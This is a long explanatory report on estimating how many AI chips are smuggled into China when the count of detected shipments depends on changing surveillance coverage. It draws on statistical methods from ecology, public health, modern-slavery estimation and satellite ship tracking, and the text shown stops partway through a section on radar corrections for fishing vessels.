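# Estimating covert AI chip shipments when detection depends on sensor coverage

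## What is being estimated, and what can surveillance see of it?

AI chips are the processors that train and run large AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the ones discussed here. Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to send the most capable of them to China, and for most of that time its default has been to refuse one. Some still reach China through front companies, false paperwork and third countries. Customs services, prosecutors and journalists uncover part of this trade, and analysts try to estimate its total size from that part.

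If 20 covert shipments are discovered in one year and 60 in the next, smuggling may have tripled, from 200 shipments to 600, with one in ten discovered each year. Or smugglers may have sent 200 shipments in both years, while newly hired inspectors raised the share discovered from 10 percent to 30. The counts fit equally well if both the number of shipments and the share discovered changed. There may have been 300 shipments in the second year with a 20 percent chance of discovering each, or 100 with a 60 percent chance, in which case smuggling halved while discoveries tripled.

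### The quantities involved

The flow is the true number of covert shipments in a period, or of chips in them. The detected count is the number that surveillance, enforcement or reporting brought to light, and the detection probability is the chance that a given covert shipment is included in that count. This probability depends partly on collection effort, meaning how much searching was done (satellite passes, inspections, investigator hours). It also depends on sensor coverage, the share of places and times that a sensor or a source of records could observe. Coverage can be wide even when effort is small, as when a customs office has authority over every crate at an airport but its officers open hardly any. Smugglers can also lower the detection probability by hiding their goods better, even if effort and coverage stay the same.

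Outsiders seldom get a direct figure for detection effort. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Congress raised the 2026 budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, by 23 percent, with several million dollars set aside for semiconductor enforcement. The increase makes more investigation likely, but it doesn't show where the extra investigators will look or how much more they will find.

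Some reported covert shipments are false detections, meaning that the shipment was lawful or never took place. In 2025 Malaysia investigated reports that a Chinese company in the country was using Nvidia servers for AI development and found no evidence of illicit trade, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. An analyst who had counted those reports as smuggling would have had to remove them, although the investigators may have missed something.

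The choice of unit can also change an estimate a good deal, because shipments range from a handful of chips to thousands and newer chips do far more work than older ones. Analysts therefore often convert chips into H100-equivalents, which express computing capacity as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, bases the conversion on the number of 8-bit operations a chip performs per second. By that measure, the 400 older A100 chips in one Florida case equal 126 H100-equivalents, while 50,000 mostly newer chips in another case equal about 111,000. Epoch AI lists twelve cases of alleged diversion, the redirection of lawfully sold chips to a buyer or country barred from receiving them, and two of the twelve account for about nine-tenths of the computing capacity. A thirteenth case of ordinary size would raise the number of cases by a twelfth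 but barely change the total number of chips.

Estimates also depend on where along the route chips are counted. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025 covers chips that physically entered China. It excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent from data centers abroad and diversions known to have failed, which make up most of a seizure count.

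### What the rules forbade, and when

Whether a shipment belongs in the flow depends on the rules in force on the day it moved. The first broad controls on advanced chips date from October 7, 2022. They covered chips at about the level of Nvidia's A100 and above, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips and could still be sold to China (Grunewald and Aird, *AI chip smuggling into China*, 2023). A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the technical limits and extended the license requirement to many destinations besides China, with most changes taking effect on November 17, 2023. Nvidia then developed the H20 to comply. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a license for the H20 too. It lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

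The next large change loosened the controls. Since January 15, 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have reviewed applications to export the H200 and comparable chips to China case by case. The exporter must certify, among other things, that shipments to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

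In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25, and stopped shipping them in November, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). Beijing had meanwhile restricted imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland.

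The United States tightened its chip export rules again on November 19, 2026. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license, with an exception for certain American-owned recipients, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chips going to data centers anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China also need one. The destination-based requirement previously covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), but not these five.

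These dates affect the count. An H200 in a Shanghai data center in 2025 was close to proof of smuggling. An H200 found there at the end of 2026 may have come from the United States under license. If it came through Malaysia, it is probably still contraband, because the January rule kept the presumption of refusal for chips re-exported from abroad. The chip looks the same either way, so false detections have become easier to make. The November rule alone can raise the detected count, because a sale to a Malaysian-owned data center that needed no license on November 18 may have needed one the next day.

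### From the maker to the Chinese buyer

Server makers such as the American firm Supermicro build Nvidia's chips into servers, often eight to a machine. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird estimated that year's smuggling in the hundreds of chips and described two ways to divert large numbers. Smugglers could set up many shell companies in third countries, each placing small orders with distributors. Or they could run a few real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from Nvidia or the server makers, and send most of the chips on to China. Buying in bulk yields more chips per seller, but sellers vet bulk buyers more strictly.

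The seller is therefore the first party able to notice. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff inspected the site. Press reports say Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the 50,000 missing chips as possibly diverted and allows that none of them may have gone to China.

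Front companies leave traces in company registers and bank transfers. Morrison Foerster summarizes three sets of American charges. Janford Realtor, the Florida company with the 400 A100s, had no legitimate role in the chip industry. Prosecutors allege that it drew up fake contracts for customers in Malaysia and Thailand and that the scheme brought in nearly $4 million from China. ALX Solutions of California was founded 20 days after the license requirement for the chips it allegedly shipped. It named freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia as the final recipients, and it failed an end-use check in Singapore, in which officials visit to see whether the goods are at the declared location. In the investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, workers at American warehouses allegedly replaced the manufacturer's labels with labels for an invented brand and classified the chips as "adapters".

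Nearly all of this detail comes from court files, which appear well after the shipments they describe. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and described these steps publicly in November 2026. The Janford indictment of November 2025 covers conduct going back to September 2023. A single arrest can therefore add two years of old shipments to the detected count at once, and an analyst who dates them by the indictment will mistake the delayed detection for a surge in shipments.

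Inside China the trade is more open, since selling these chips there is legal and sellers want customers. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Epoch AI draws on both reports. A listing shows only that a seller claims to have stock, and two shops may be offering the same servers.

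| Stage | Sources that could notice | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sale by maker or distributor | Seller's customer checks, site visits, court file | A real business that resells part of its stock |
| Purchase by a front company | Bank and company records, whistleblower, court file | Firms that nobody has had cause to examine |
| Export under a false label | Customs declaration, cargo inspection | The declaration holds only what the shipper wrote; officers open few crates |
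| Transit through a third country | Cargo inspection, end-use check, ship or aircraft track | The track shows the vehicle and nothing of its load |
| Crossing into China | Customs declaration, ship or aircraft track | Undeclared goods; foreign inspectors have no access |
| Resale in China | Marketplace listing, reporter | Deals that the end user arranges privately |
| Use in a data center | Satellite image, signal from the chip | The image shows a building, whoever supplied its chips; a chip without a tracking function sends no signal |

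The last source in the table is largely a proposal. ETV Bharat lists a bill before the Senate in November 2026 that would have the Commerce Department track AI chips.

### Air, road and sea

Smugglers can move chips by plane, truck or ship. A single server can be worth several hundred thousand dollars, so air freight costs little compared with the goods. Trucks are an option when the route crosses a land border, such as the one between Vietnam and China or between Hong Kong and the mainland. Grunewald and Aird expected smugglers to favor third countries with busy cargo airports or container ports. The share moved by each mode is unknown, and Epoch AI's list of cases gives chip models and quantities but no mode of transport.

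Analysts track shipping mainly with two sensors. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is the radio signal by which ships broadcast their identity and position, and synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images ships from orbit, even at night and through cloud. Both show vessels but not their cargo, so a container ship looks the same with or without smuggled servers aboard. Aircraft tracking signals have the same limit. Ship sightings are therefore not evidence about chips, but research on ships that evade surveillance offers useful methods. Maritime analysts have long had to correct their counts for changes in satellite coverage, and those corrections can carry over to inspections and court cases.

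### Seventy-two servers at Kuala Lumpur

On June 5, 2026, customs officers inspected a warehouse in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips. Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026) reports that the servers were worth 52.9 million ringgit, or nearly $13 million, and were listed in the paperwork as "computer components". The Straits Times adds that they arrived by air and that Malaysia was listed as a stop on the way to another Asian country.

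Most of the sources in the table would have missed this shipment. AIS and SAR would not have helped because the servers went by air. An aircraft track would have shown an ordinary cargo flight, and the customs declaration was false. Officers in the warehouse found the servers, but it is not public whether they were there on a tip or on a routine round. Finding 72 servers on a routine round would suggest that many more were in the unopened crates, while finding them on a tip would be much weaker evidence of that.

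It is also not certain that the servers were going to China. CNA's *Malaysian customs foil US$13 million AI chip smuggling bid* reports that the airport's customs director declined to say where the servers came from, where they were headed or where their chips were made. Malaysia introduced its permit requirement for American AI chips only in 2025, so a shipment like this one could have passed through the same warehouse two years earlier without breaking that rule.

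On October 15, officers at the airport seized 30 more servers, this time declared as electrical components and worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). This was less than half the number seized in June, but the total value was nearly the same, which suggests the October servers were more powerful. If every server held eight chips, the seizures contained 576 chips in June and 240 in October. Customs released neither the number of chips nor the models, so outsiders can't convert the seizures into H100-equivalents.

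Even the number of shipments is open to dispute. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that customs linked at least five cases to the same syndicate, with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit in total. The June and October seizures add up to about 102 million, so the other three were either small or outside that sum. An analyst working from these two announcements would count two shipments, rather than the customs department's five. Both counts leave out any shipments that the syndicate got through.

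## When can a rise in smuggling be told from a rise in surveillance?

### The count equation

Suppose covert shipments occur independently at an average rate of L per year, and surveillance detects each with probability p. The expected number of detections per year is then L × p. We can estimate only this product from the number of detections, so the 60 discoveries in the opening example could come from 600 shipments with a 10% chance of detection or 100 with a 60% chance.

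Several years of counts can't separate L from p if both stay the same. Statisticians usually model independent events with a Poisson distribution, in which the mean determines both the typical count and its scatter from year to year. If shipments follow a Poisson distribution with mean L, detected shipments follow one with mean Lp. An analyst who records 20, 23, 18 and 19 detections in four years learns that Lp is about 20 but nothing about L or p alone. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) traces this problem to a 1998 paper by Moreno and Giron. Researchers have got around it by using either a set of complete records for comparison or outside information about how often people report.

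A claim about growth requires less than the full value of p. Dividing one year's equation by the previous year's gives:

growth in the flow = growth in the detected count ÷ growth in the detection probability

If the count of detected shipments tripled while the detection probability p doubled, the flow grew by half, whether p went from 5 to 10 percent or from 40 to 80. Estimating the size of the flow does require knowing p itself. A good log of inspector hours may therefore be enough to show a trend, even though it could never be enough to estimate the total.

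False detections complicate both claims. If b of them enter the record each year, the expected count becomes Lp + b. More surveillance can raise b as well as p, because inspectors who open twice as many lawful crates have twice as many chances to misjudge one, and new teams may follow weaker leads. If the flow stays at 200 while p rises from 10 to 20 percent and b rises from 2 to 12, the expected count goes from 22 to 52. An analyst who knows that p doubled but overlooks b will halve 52 to get 26, compare that with 22, and report that smuggling grew by 18 percent.

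False detections distort estimates of size more, because dividing by p inflates them along with the real ones. At a detection probability of 10 percent, each false detection adds ten nonexistent shipments to the estimate. Analysts can lower b by counting only court-confirmed cases, but this also lowers p and delays the record by years.

### Effort logs and test targets

The simplest correction is to divide the count by the collection effort. If customs officers found 20 shipments in 1,000 inspections one year and 60 in 3,000 the next, the rate was 20 per thousand in both years, and the extra inspections alone could explain the higher count.

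This works while p is small. When p is larger, some of the extra inspections fall on shipments that officers would have found anyway. If a given amount of effort misses 70 percent of shipments, twice the effort misses 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. The detection probability then rises from 30 to 51 percent, a factor of 1.7. If the flow hasn't changed, an analyst who divides the number of detections by 2 will wrongly estimate a 15 percent decline.

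In principle, an analyst can also use the diminishing returns to estimate the size of the flow. With a steady flow of 100 shipments, those two levels of effort would yield 30 and 51 detections. Their ratio, 1.7, is one plus the share of shipments missed at the lower effort, so the analyst can infer that 70 percent were missed and that the flow was 100. But chance could easily produce counts of 27 and 54 instead, which give a ratio of 2, and therefore a miss rate of 100 percent and an infinite flow. Effort logs are much more reliable for estimating relative change than for estimating the size of the flow.

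With data from many offices or years, an analyst can fit a regression that relates L to the drivers of smuggling, such as the price of chips in China, and p to effort. A common version is called the Pogit model. According to *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021), this model needs constraints or prior information, such as a known national reporting rate. The paper fitted the model to inpatient visits for diabetes and compared the result with a fit to all visits, but smuggling data would rarely allow such a check.

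The analyst also has to decide which variables belong in the equation for p and which belong in the equation for L. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), whose main application is tuberculosis in Brazil, shows that the analyst can't determine this from the counts. For example, more inspectors find more shipments, so the number of inspectors at an airport belongs in the equation for p. But it may also belong in the equation for L, because governments post inspectors where smuggling is heavy and smugglers avoid airports that have many inspectors.

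If Congress raises an enforcement budget because smuggling has grown, enforcement effort and smuggling rise together. A regression that treats effort only as a cause of detection will attribute the whole increase in detections to surveillance and miss the growth in smuggling. Changes in effort are most useful when they are unrelated to smuggling, such as those caused by a broken scanner or a strike by customs staff. If nobody recorded effort, analysts use proxies such as governance scores, which have their own problems.

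An agency can estimate p, the probability of detecting a shipment, directly by planting test targets. For example, it could send 50 crates of dummy servers through an airport under false paperwork without warning the inspectors. If the inspectors found 15, p would be about 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 19 to 44. A year with 60 real detections would then imply about 200 shipments, with a range of 137 to 314 based on that interval. Repeating the test each year would show whether p had changed. *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring* uses experiments to study a similar problem, how easily people find snares set for wild animals.

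The dummy shipments have to be as hard to find as real smuggled shipments. An agency will probably copy smuggling methods it already knows, and its inspectors know them too. They would then find a larger share of the dummies than of the real shipments, so the estimate of p would be too high and the estimate of the flow too low.

### Repeated looks at the same places

Ecologists have the same problem when they count birds, since a low count can mean few birds or poor visibility. Their standard method is to visit each site more than once within a short time.

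Occupancy models use only whether each visit found anything. If 100 of 200 warehouses hold smuggled servers, and inspectors visit each warehouse twice with a 40 percent chance of noticing the servers on each visit, they will on average find servers on both visits at 16 warehouses and on exactly one visit at 48. An analyst who sees only these results can estimate p, the chance of detection on each visit, because among warehouses with at least one find, the share with two should be p ÷ (2 − p). Here that share is 16 out of 64, which gives p = 40 percent. At that rate, inspectors would miss 36 percent of the occupied warehouses in two visits, so the 64 warehouses with finds are 64 percent of the occupied warehouses, which gives a total of 100.

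*N-Mixture Models for Estimating Population Size from Spatially Replicated Counts* (Royle, 2004) introduced N-mixture models, which use the number of items found on each visit. The basic version assumes that the number of items at each site follows a Poisson distribution and that each visit detects every item with the same probability p. Two visits to the same site give nearly the same count when p is close to 1, and almost unrelated counts when p is close to 0, because both counts then depend mostly on chance. Under these assumptions, the correlation across sites between first and second counts equals p. If visits find 3 servers on average and the correlation is 0.3, the estimated average is 3 / 0.3 = 10 servers per warehouse.

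The repeat visits supply the information that single counts lack. *spAbundance* (2023), which describes software for fitting these models, requires more than one survey for at least some sites, but not for every site. The population must also stay the same between visits. *Estimates from non-replicated population surveys rely on critical assumptions* describes a consensus that both conditions are necessary, which some recent studies of single-visit surveys have challenged.

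Smuggled servers would often break the second condition. If traders move stock out between visits and new stock arrives, the two counts become less correlated, so the estimate of p is too low and the estimated number of servers is too high. Clustering causes the opposite error. Suppose a few warehouses hold most of the goods, so that the variance in the number of servers per warehouse is three times the mean instead of equal to it. With a true p of 0.3, the correlation rises to 0.56. An analyst who takes this as the detection probability will estimate 5.3 servers per warehouse when the true average is 10.

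Statisticians disagree about how reliable N‐mixture models are. Barker, Schofield and colleagues (2018), in *On the reliability of N‐mixture models for count data*, recommend that researchers who need absolute numbers collect separate data on detection. For relative numbers, they consider an ordinary Poisson regression sufficient if it includes variables that control for changes in the detection probability, p. A second 2018 paper by the same four statisticians, *On the robustness of N‐mixture models* (Link, Schofield and colleagues), found that small violations of the assumptions can cause large errors, and that the usual tests of fit are unlikely to reveal them. *Disease‐structured N‐mixture models* cites one of their results, in which double counting fewer than one animal in twenty biased the estimate by 21 percent. This is worrying for smuggling data, because two offices may well report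 the same servers. *Counting Cats* notes that false positives also bias the results.

*Disease‐structured N‐mixture models* cites the ecologist Kéry's conclusion that most N-mixture models are well identifiable, meaning that the data can separate abundance from detection, and that problems arise when the number of sites is small. *Comparing N-mixture models and GLMMs for relative abundance estimation* tested this on 396 sets of bird counts made by volunteers. The estimates were unstable in 6 percent of cases with the basic model and in 37 percent with a version that allows for clustering. The product of abundance and detection was stable in 93 to 98 percent of the datasets, and the instability was in the ratio between them. In the unstable cases, the model therefore recovered little information beyond the raw counts.

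The problem is worse when detection is low. Dennis, Morgan and Ridout (2014), in *Computational Aspects of N-Mixture Models*, showed that the estimated population can be infinite when the detection probability p and the number of visits are small, and both are probably small for covert trade. Madsen and Royle (2023), in *A review of N-mixture models*, accept that the parameters "may not be clearly identifiable" and offer a diagnostic. Because Royle introduced the models, this means that critics and proponents now agree that the problem exists and differ mainly on how often it matters.

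Estimated trends can also be biased. In a simulation of prairie-chickens, *Using an individual-based model to assess common biases in lek-based count data* found that an N-mixture model underestimated population growth. When crowding affected how many birds came to the places where observers counted them, the model's population estimates were too high in the first years and too low in later ones. Estimates of smuggling could show a similar pattern if smugglers hide their goods better as volumes grow.

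Serial numbers would help a good deal. Link and colleagues recommend spending resources on recaptures of marked animals, and a server with a serial number is already marked. An inspector who recorded the number could tell on the next visit whether the same server was still there. Repeated visits suit surveillance that leaves the servers in place, because officials can't find a server again once they have seized it.

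Reports of the same event by several people can substitute for repeat visits. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses residents' duplicate reports of the same incident. The first report establishes that the incident exists, and later ones show how fast reports arrive. If that rate is one every 20 days and an incident lasts 30 days, the chance that nobody reports it is about 22 percent. News stories about a smuggling case would make poor duplicates because reporters often follow up each other's work.

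### Comparing two independent sources

When two sources record individual shipments, an analyst can compare their lists. Let source A find n1 shipments and source B find n2, with m shipments on both lists. If the sources work independently, B's success among A's finds is a fair sample of its success overall, so m ÷ n1 estimates B's detection probability. Dividing B's count by that probability gives the total:

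N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose 60 shipments move in a year, A finds 20 of them, B finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists. B found half of A's shipments, so its 30 must be half of the total, which gives an estimate of 60. The next year A's coverage doubles, so A finds 40, B finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The estimate is 40 × 30 / 20, which is still 60. But the number of distinct shipments detected has risen from 40 to 50, and an analyst who used only that count would have reported 25 percent growth. If the flow had instead grown to 90 with coverage unchanged from the first year, A would have found 30 and B 45, with 15 on both lists, and the estimate would have been 90.

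These figures are expected averages, and the overlap in any actual year varies by chance. An overlap of 8 in the first year would give an estimate of 75, and an overlap of 12 would give 50. The second year's estimate is more precise because the overlap is larger. Even so, a change in the flow of less than roughly 40 percent between these two years would be hard to distinguish from chance.

The table shows what happens to the estimate when an assumption fails. The true number of shipments is 60 in every row.

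| Situation | A's finds | B's finds | Overlap | Distinct finds | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| A's coverage doubles | 40 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| A passes leads to B | 20 | 30 | 15 | 35 | 40 |
| A passes leads to B and A's coverage doubles | 40 | 30 | 25 | 45 | 48 |
| B avoids A's cases | 20 | 30 | 5 | 45 | 120 |
| Both find large shipments more easily | 20 | 30 | 12 | 38 | 50 |
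| New shipments replace a fifth of the old between looks | 20 | 30 | 8 | 42 | 75 |
| A's list includes 4 false detections | 24 | 30 | 10 | 44 | 72 |

Dependence between sources can make the estimate too low or too high. If a customs office passes leads to prosecutors, or a reporter reads the indictments, the lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low. If prosecutors drop a case because another agency has taken it up, the lists overlap less and the estimate is too high. For smuggling, an underestimate seems more likely, since seizures often lead to charges.

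It might seem that steady dependence would at least leave the trend intact, but the two rows in which A passes leads to B show otherwise. The strength of the dependence, measured by the odds ratio, is the same in both. The flow is 60 both times, yet the estimate rises from 40 to 48 because A's coverage doubled. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, derive a formula that explains this. For two lists, with large numbers of cases, it reduces to:

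relative error = share that both sources miss × (r − 1)

Here r is the product of the numbers of shipments that only A found and that only B found, divided by the product of the numbers that both found and that neither found. With independent sources, r is 1 and the error disappears. In the two rows with leads, r is 0.2. The sources together miss 42 percent of shipments before the change and 25 percent after it, so the error shrinks from minus 33 percent to minus 20 percent. Better coverage still produces apparent growth of 20 percent, compared with 29 percent in distinct finds.

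Large shipments are probably easier for any source to find. In the table's example, 20 of the 60 shipments are large. A finds 60 percent of the large ones and 20 percent of the small ones, while B finds 75 percent and 37.5 percent. Large shipments are therefore overrepresented on both lists, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate to 50. Binette and Steorts prove that with two lists, variation in how easy cases are to find never raises the estimate in large samples, if each case is equally easy for both sources to find. In one of their examples, the two lists together contain 20 percent of all cases, and the estimate is only five-ninths of the true total.

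An analyst who knows the shipment sizes can estimate large and small shipments separately. In the example, A finds 12 large shipments, B finds 15, and 9 are on both lists, so the estimate is 12 × 15 / 9, or 20. For small shipments, A finds 8, B finds 15, and 3 are on both lists, which gives 40. The total is again 60. This method fails for traits that nobody records, such as how careful the smuggler was. Where possible, it is better for one source to choose its inspections at random. If B had found half of all shipments regardless of size, the overlap would have been 10 and the estimate correct, however uneven A's detection was. The estimate would still omit shipments on routes that neither source can observe.

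When the sources look at different times, changes in the population can bias the estimate. If A inspects warehouses in spring and B in autumn, some of the servers A saw will have gone by the time B arrives, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. To avoid this, an analyst can count the shipments that moved in a fixed year, whenever the records about them appeared. Delays in court files then need not bias the estimate. If only a random half of a year's eventual court cases have come out, the court list and the overlap shrink in the same proportion, so the estimate is less precise but the same on average. The delay does bias the estimate if complicated or very large cases take longer.

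False detections usually appear on only one list, so they raise that list's total without adding to the overlap, which makes the estimate too high. Missed matches have the same effect. A shipment may be described as "computer components" in a customs notice and as eight-chip servers in an indictment. An analyst who fails to connect the two will count the shipment twice and leave it out of the overlap. Malaysian customs released few details about its seizures, so outsiders would find such matches hard to make.

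### The dispute over estimates of modern slavery

Binette and Steorts trace the approach back to John Graunt's estimate of London's population in 1661. Statisticians call it multiple systems estimation when it uses more than two lists. Its best-known recent use is estimating the number of victims of modern slavery. As with smuggled chips, no survey can reach most of them, and various agencies each come across a few.

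In 2014 the British government published an estimate by the statistician Bernard Silverman that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. He based it on lists kept by police, local authorities, charities and others. One version of the data contains 2,744 distinct people on five lists, of whom 221 appear on more than one. The estimate of how many victims no agency saw depends on the pattern of overlap among those 221 people.

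With five lists, a model can allow for dependence between pairs of lists. The original analysis added a pair to the model only if the data showed significant evidence of dependence, and it assumed no further dependence among three or more lists. *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2019) tested this procedure on 10,000 simulated datasets in which the true number of unseen victims was 8,432. The average estimate was 12,193, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true number only 39.1 percent of the time. When the model included every pair from the start, the intervals contained the true number 94.4 percent of the time. Applied to the real data, that model gave a total between 6,155 and 20,761.

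Whitehead and colleagues then allowed for dependence among three lists at a time. A standard method of choosing the model now gave 5,552 victims, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485. That doesn't overlap with the interval of 9,889 to 13,063 in the analysis they were criticizing. They also cite two published estimates for the Netherlands in 2014, 17,812 and 7,840, whose intervals are far apart. Another of their objections is that the models treat each discovery as independent, when people trafficked together tend to be discovered together. This applies directly to chips, because a single arrest can expose all of a syndicate's shipments.

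Supporters of the method, including the lead author of the criticized analysis, replied in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020). Silverman's *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* reported that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers, and that other fitting methods may select one of these models.

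Binette and Steorts tried to settle part of the argument by testing estimates against known totals. They treated everyone on one list as a population of known size and estimated that size from the overlaps among the other lists. The British local authorities, for example, had recorded 94 people, 40 of whom also appeared on other lists. Across 10 such tests, leaving out one in which the lists had no overlap, the estimates were on average 16 to 41 percent too low, depending on the model. The 95 percent intervals contained the true value in 60 to 90 percent of the tests. Binette and Steorts call the results "highly encouraging" but acknowledge the main limitation, which is that everyone in the test populations was already known to at least one agency. People no agency ever sees may be quite different.

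More data from the lists can't remove that doubt because, as Binette and Steorts explain, estimating how many cases are on none of the lists always depends on an assumption that can't be tested with the lists. They also show that extra lists help less than one might hope. In a model where agencies miss three-quarters of all cases and some cases are moderately easier to find than others, the estimate is about half the true number, and going from three lists to six makes almost no difference.

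A later review of methods for the United Kingdom, published in Policing Insight, still puts the method among the best available, alongside carefully designed surveys. Analysts of the chip trade have fewer alternatives because smugglers don't answer surveys. If they have only one list, they can fall back on estimators that give just a bound.

For chips, two-source estimates are probably most useful as rough lower limits on the number of shipments. The most likely problems are that the sources share leads and that large shipments are easier to detect, and both push the estimate down. The estimate works as a lower limit only if the analyst has removed false detections and matched the records carefully, because errors in either step push it up.

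Whitehead and colleagues suggest tracking the observed number, adjusted for known changes in detection, instead of trying to estimate the unseen one. Barker and colleagues recommend something close to this for animals. In the two-source example, the sources together detected 40 of 60 shipments in the first year and 50 of 60 in the second. An analyst who didn't know the totals but knew that detection had become 25 percent more likely could divide 50 by 1.25, get 40, and correctly conclude that smuggling hadn't grown.

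## How do analysts of shipping correct for satellite and radio coverage?

Researchers who count ships in satellite images have a record of the searches that found nothing, which most researchers who study smuggling lack. The European Space Agency catalogs its radar images, including those that show empty water, so an analyst can tell whether a low monthly count reflects few ships or few images. Many ships also broadcast their positions, so researchers can check how many of those ships the radar detected.

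### Why a broadcasting ship can go unheard

International rules require AIS on ships of 300 gross tons or more, according to *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies* (2018), but exempt fishing vessels, as Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) point out in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*. A ship's transmitter sends its position every two seconds to three minutes, but the position is recorded only if a station or satellite receives it. Stations on land have a limited range, and signals from farther out reach only satellites. Satellites don't cover every stretch of ocean all the time, so hours can pass between recorded positions.

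Satellites receive ships' radio messages less reliably where traffic is heavy. Nearby ships take turns on the same two radio channels, but a satellite picks up ships across thousands of kilometers that can't coordinate with one another, so their messages collide and some are lost. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) mapped the world's coastal waters in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* and found most of the untracked transport and energy vessels in Asia. They warn that many of these vessels may have been broadcasting where satellite reception was poor.

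Jamming causes another kind of gap. AIS takes a ship's position from GPS or a similar system, so a jammer on shore can make a ship vanish from the map, or appear somewhere it never went, while its transmitter works normally. Crews can also falsify their position. A jammer usually disturbs many ships in the same area at once, which helps analysts distinguish jamming from a crew switching off its own transmitter.

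### What radar misses

SAR needs no cooperation from the ship. Detection software compares each pixel of the image with the surrounding water and marks a possible vessel where:

pixel brightness > average brightness of the water + n × its standard deviation

The detection threshold is the water's average brightness plus n standard deviations, where the analyst chooses n. Suppose the average is 10, the standard deviation is 2, and n is 14. The threshold is then 38, so a small boat with a brightness of 45 is detected. If waves raise the standard deviation to 3, the threshold rises to 52 and the same boat is missed. A drop in detections during a stormy season can therefore be mistaken for small boats staying in port.

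Large ships are much easier to detect. Paolo and colleagues used images from Sentinel-1, a European pair of radar satellites with a resolution of about 20 meters. They estimate that their method detects more than 95 percent of vessels longer than 50 meters and around 80 percent of those between 25 and 50 meters, with a steep drop below that. A ship broadside to the radar reflects more than one pointing toward it, and metal reflects more than wood. Detection also falls when vessels are within a kilometer of each other, which makes it harder to find two ships transferring cargo.

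The radar also has to be overhead at the right time. Each Sentinel-1 satellite repeats its track every 12 days, so two satellites cover the same place about every six days. If a ship spends three days in an area, the chance that a pass falls within its stay is 50 percent with two satellites and 25 percent with one. If the radar detects 80 percent of the ships it passes over, it would record 40 percent of visits with two satellites and 20 percent with one.

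### The correction, step by step

Kroodsma and colleagues published a full version of the correction for longline vessels, which catch tuna with long lines of hooks. They bought 24 images that the Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2 took between August 2019 and January 2020. Fifteen covered waters north of Madagascar, and nine covered part of the Pacific between Kiribati and French Polynesia.

The first step is to match radar detections to AIS tracks. A ship's nearest recorded position may be hours away from the time of the image, so the researchers used a year of AIS data, some 10 billion positions, to map where ships of a given type and speed tend to be after a given interval. From this they calculated a probability for every pairing of a ship with a detection. They accepted the most probable pairs first and stopped at a threshold below which the detection was more likely to be an unknown vessel.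 Before matching, they had to remove hundreds of AIS beacons that crews had attached to their fishing lines. The beacons outnumbered the vessels in these waters several times over.

The radar had detected 493 vessels. Of these, 391 matched a ship that was broadcasting, and 102 did not.

The second step is to estimate how often the radar detects a vessel of each size. AIS recorded 529 appearances of broadcasting vessels inside the imaged areas, and the radar missed about a quarter of them. It detected vessels 20 meters long about 20 percent of the time and vessels 60 meters long more than 90 percent of the time. The rate rose roughly linearly between those lengths.

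The third step is to divide the unmatched detections in each size class by the detection probability for that class. The table shows this calculation for an invented fleet, with probabilities close to those in the study.

| Length | Vessels detected | Detection probability | Estimated vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 8 | 20% | 40 |
| 40 m | 22 | 55% | 40 |
| 60 m | 18 | 90% | 20 |
| Total | 48 | | 100 |

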